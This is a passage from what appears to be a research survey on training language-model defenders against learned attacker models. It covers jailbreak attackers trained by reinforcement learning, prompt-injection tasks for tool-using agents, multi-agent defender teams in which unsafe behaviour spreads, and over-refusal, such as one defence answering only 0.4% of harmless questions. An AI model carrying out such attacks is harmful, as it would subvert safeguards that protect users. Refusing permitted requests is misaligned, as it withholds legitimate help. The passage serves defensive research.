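| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 96.9 ± 1.0% | 73.3% |

Removing any part made the defender less safe on average and left its usefulness almost unchanged. Each version was run only three times and the results varied widely, so the differences in safety are suggestive at best. Bullwinkel and colleagues say a head start helps because an untrained attacker is too easy to deflect, so the defender learns little from it.

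Training against an attacker with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion lowered the WildJailbreak attack rate from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender also answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report a gap in compliance between their defender and AdvGame's, but most of it comes from how the two groups measured compliance. Their defender answered 95.6% of the harmless XSTest questions when trained against the smaller attacker, and AdvGame's answered 81.2%. They took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, who measured the original model at 82.4%, whereas they measured it at 95.6% themselves. Each defender therefore scored close to its own starting point.

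The study's attacker lost variety during training and settled on a few ways of framing its requests, much as a GAN's generator can undergo mode collapse. Of the study's findings, this is the most relevant to larger groups of attackers. GRPO may encourage this loss of variety, because a framing that beats the group's average becomes more common in later groups. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that preserve randomness in word choice. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can express the same trick in many words, so they suggest rewarding new strategies instead. They also suspect that the narrow attacks explain why the defender remained fairly weak against DAN.

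*Active Attacks* describes the same problem in attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Its remedy is to retrain the target periodically, so that familiar attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for Self-RedTeam's variety, but Microsoft's attacker collapsed even though its defender was also learning.

*CHASE* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the source of the attacks matters. It compared two defenders that differed only in the source of their training prompts. The first trained on prompts from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, and the second on prompts from a single existing attack method. The first reduced attack success by 43.2% on average across several kinds of attack, and the second by 28.6%. The gap was widest on attacks that worked very differently from the existing method.

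### Agents that use tools

A language model acting as an agent can also encounter malicious instructions in web pages, documents or the descriptions of its tools. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains one attacker to construct whole tasks, including the user's request, the available tools and what those tools return. One defender then tries to complete the legitimate part of each task over several steps. The defender earns a point for staying safe and another for doing the legitimate work, and loses a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score over several attempts.

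An attack that succeeds every time earns the attacker a high reward but teaches the defender nothing under GRPO, because no attempt is better than the others. AgentSafeEvo therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| | Original model | Trained against a fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
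| Successful attacks, MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| Planning tasks completed without attacks, ALFWorld | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |

The fixed attacker still wrote new tasks throughout training, but its strategy didn't change. Letting the attacker learn lowered the Agent-SafetyBench rate from 31.0% to 22.9%, and adding the extra weighting lowered it to 17.8%. Applying the weights only to the attacker's training lowered it further, to 14.1%, but the defender then completed only 29.1% of the planning tasks.

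AgentSafeEvo uses zero-sum rewards, and its agent became both safer and better at most tasks. So a zero-sum game doesn't always produce the useless attacks that Paulus and colleagues describe, at least when the defender's score includes completing legitimate work.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 100 held-out scenarios. Training made the defender much more robust: the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model, but 49.8% against the final defender it had trained with.

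### When more than two models learn

Training can involve many models and still have only two players. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains an agent against every earlier version of one attacker, so that the agent doesn't forget old defences as it learns new ones. The saved attackers form a population, but only the latest one is still learning, so the paper correctly describes the contest as a two-player zero-sum game.

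*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains three models as attacker, defender and judge. The judge learns to classify answers as unsafe, simple refusals, or safe and helpful, using labels that several other models have voted on. It doesn't compete with either player, so the contest still has two sides. The attacker also trains against several other, fixed models, and loses reward when its attacks resemble its earlier successful ones. After ten rounds of training, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender succeeded 4.6% of the time on one benchmark, down from 31.5%. These results don't separate the effect of training the judge from that of the rest of the system.

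Some systems train several defenders that work together. In *Evo-MARL* (2025), the defenders learn jointly while a separate process changes attack prompts and keeps the most effective ones. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a group of attackers and a group of defenders at the same time. It rewards each attacker when the defenders' final output is harmful, and bases each defender's reward on both its own answers and the final output. This is a contest between teams whose members' choices can interact, so it lacks the guarantees of a two-player game. To make learning steadier, training compares each member's reward with its group's average.

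Pan and colleagues tested teams of three defenders connected in different ways. The table shows how often an attack hidden in the user's instructions made a team of 7-billion-parameter models produce harmful output during coding tasks. The last column gives the share of agents trained with AdvEvo-MARL that behaved unsafely at any point.

| Connections between agents | No safety training | Separate guard agent | AdvEvo-MARL | Unsafe agents with AdvEvo-MARL |
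|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 22.3% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| Tree | 29.1% | 10.3% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 34.9% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 40.5% |

The method did slightly better than a guard agent on these tasks, without running an extra model. But when all the agents could talk to one another, unsafe behaviour often spread even though most final outputs were safe. This could matter a great deal if agents can act before the team gives its final answer.

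In the test where one agent had turned malicious, training the defenders together made the team 12% more robust than training them individually. Training against attackers that learned gave a similar advantage over training against a fixed set of attacks in that test, but only a marginal one in the other two. These comparisons support joint training and adaptive attacks, but they don't show that several attackers are better than one, because every experiment used three-agent teams and Pan and colleagues report no test that varied the number of attackers.

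### Testing whether more attackers help

As in robot control, a fair comparison of different numbers of attackers requires equal total computation. For language models, that total includes the judge's computation and any preliminary training of the attackers. Self-RedTeam took 44–48% longer than defender-only training when neither included the conversation training, so comparing methods at equal numbers of steps can favour the one that uses more computation per step. The comparison should also include a single larger attacker, since Microsoft's results suggest that a stronger opponent may help without adding more attackers.

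As in games, researchers also have to separate the effect of having varied attackers from the effect of having more of them. If three copies of an attacker trained by GRPO all settle on the same framing, the defender gains little from the extra two. Experiments should therefore measure how much the attackers differ in strategy as well as in wording, and include a version with a single attacker rewarded for changing its strategy.

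Known benchmarks and adaptive attack programs don't measure what an attacker could learn by concentrating on one defender. The frozen defenders should therefore also be tested against newly trained attackers, as the Go programs were, and against kinds of attack absent from training. AgentSafeEvo's test on held-out scenarios used new tasks, but the attackers came from the same training run as the defenders.

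Low attack success is hard to interpret without measuring how often the defender refuses harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B. It blocked almost all harmful answers, but it also reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Researchers could adjust defenders to refuse harmless requests equally often before comparing their resistance to attacks. If training against a group of attackers made a defender safer only by making it refuse more, the defender's advantage would disappear in this comparison.
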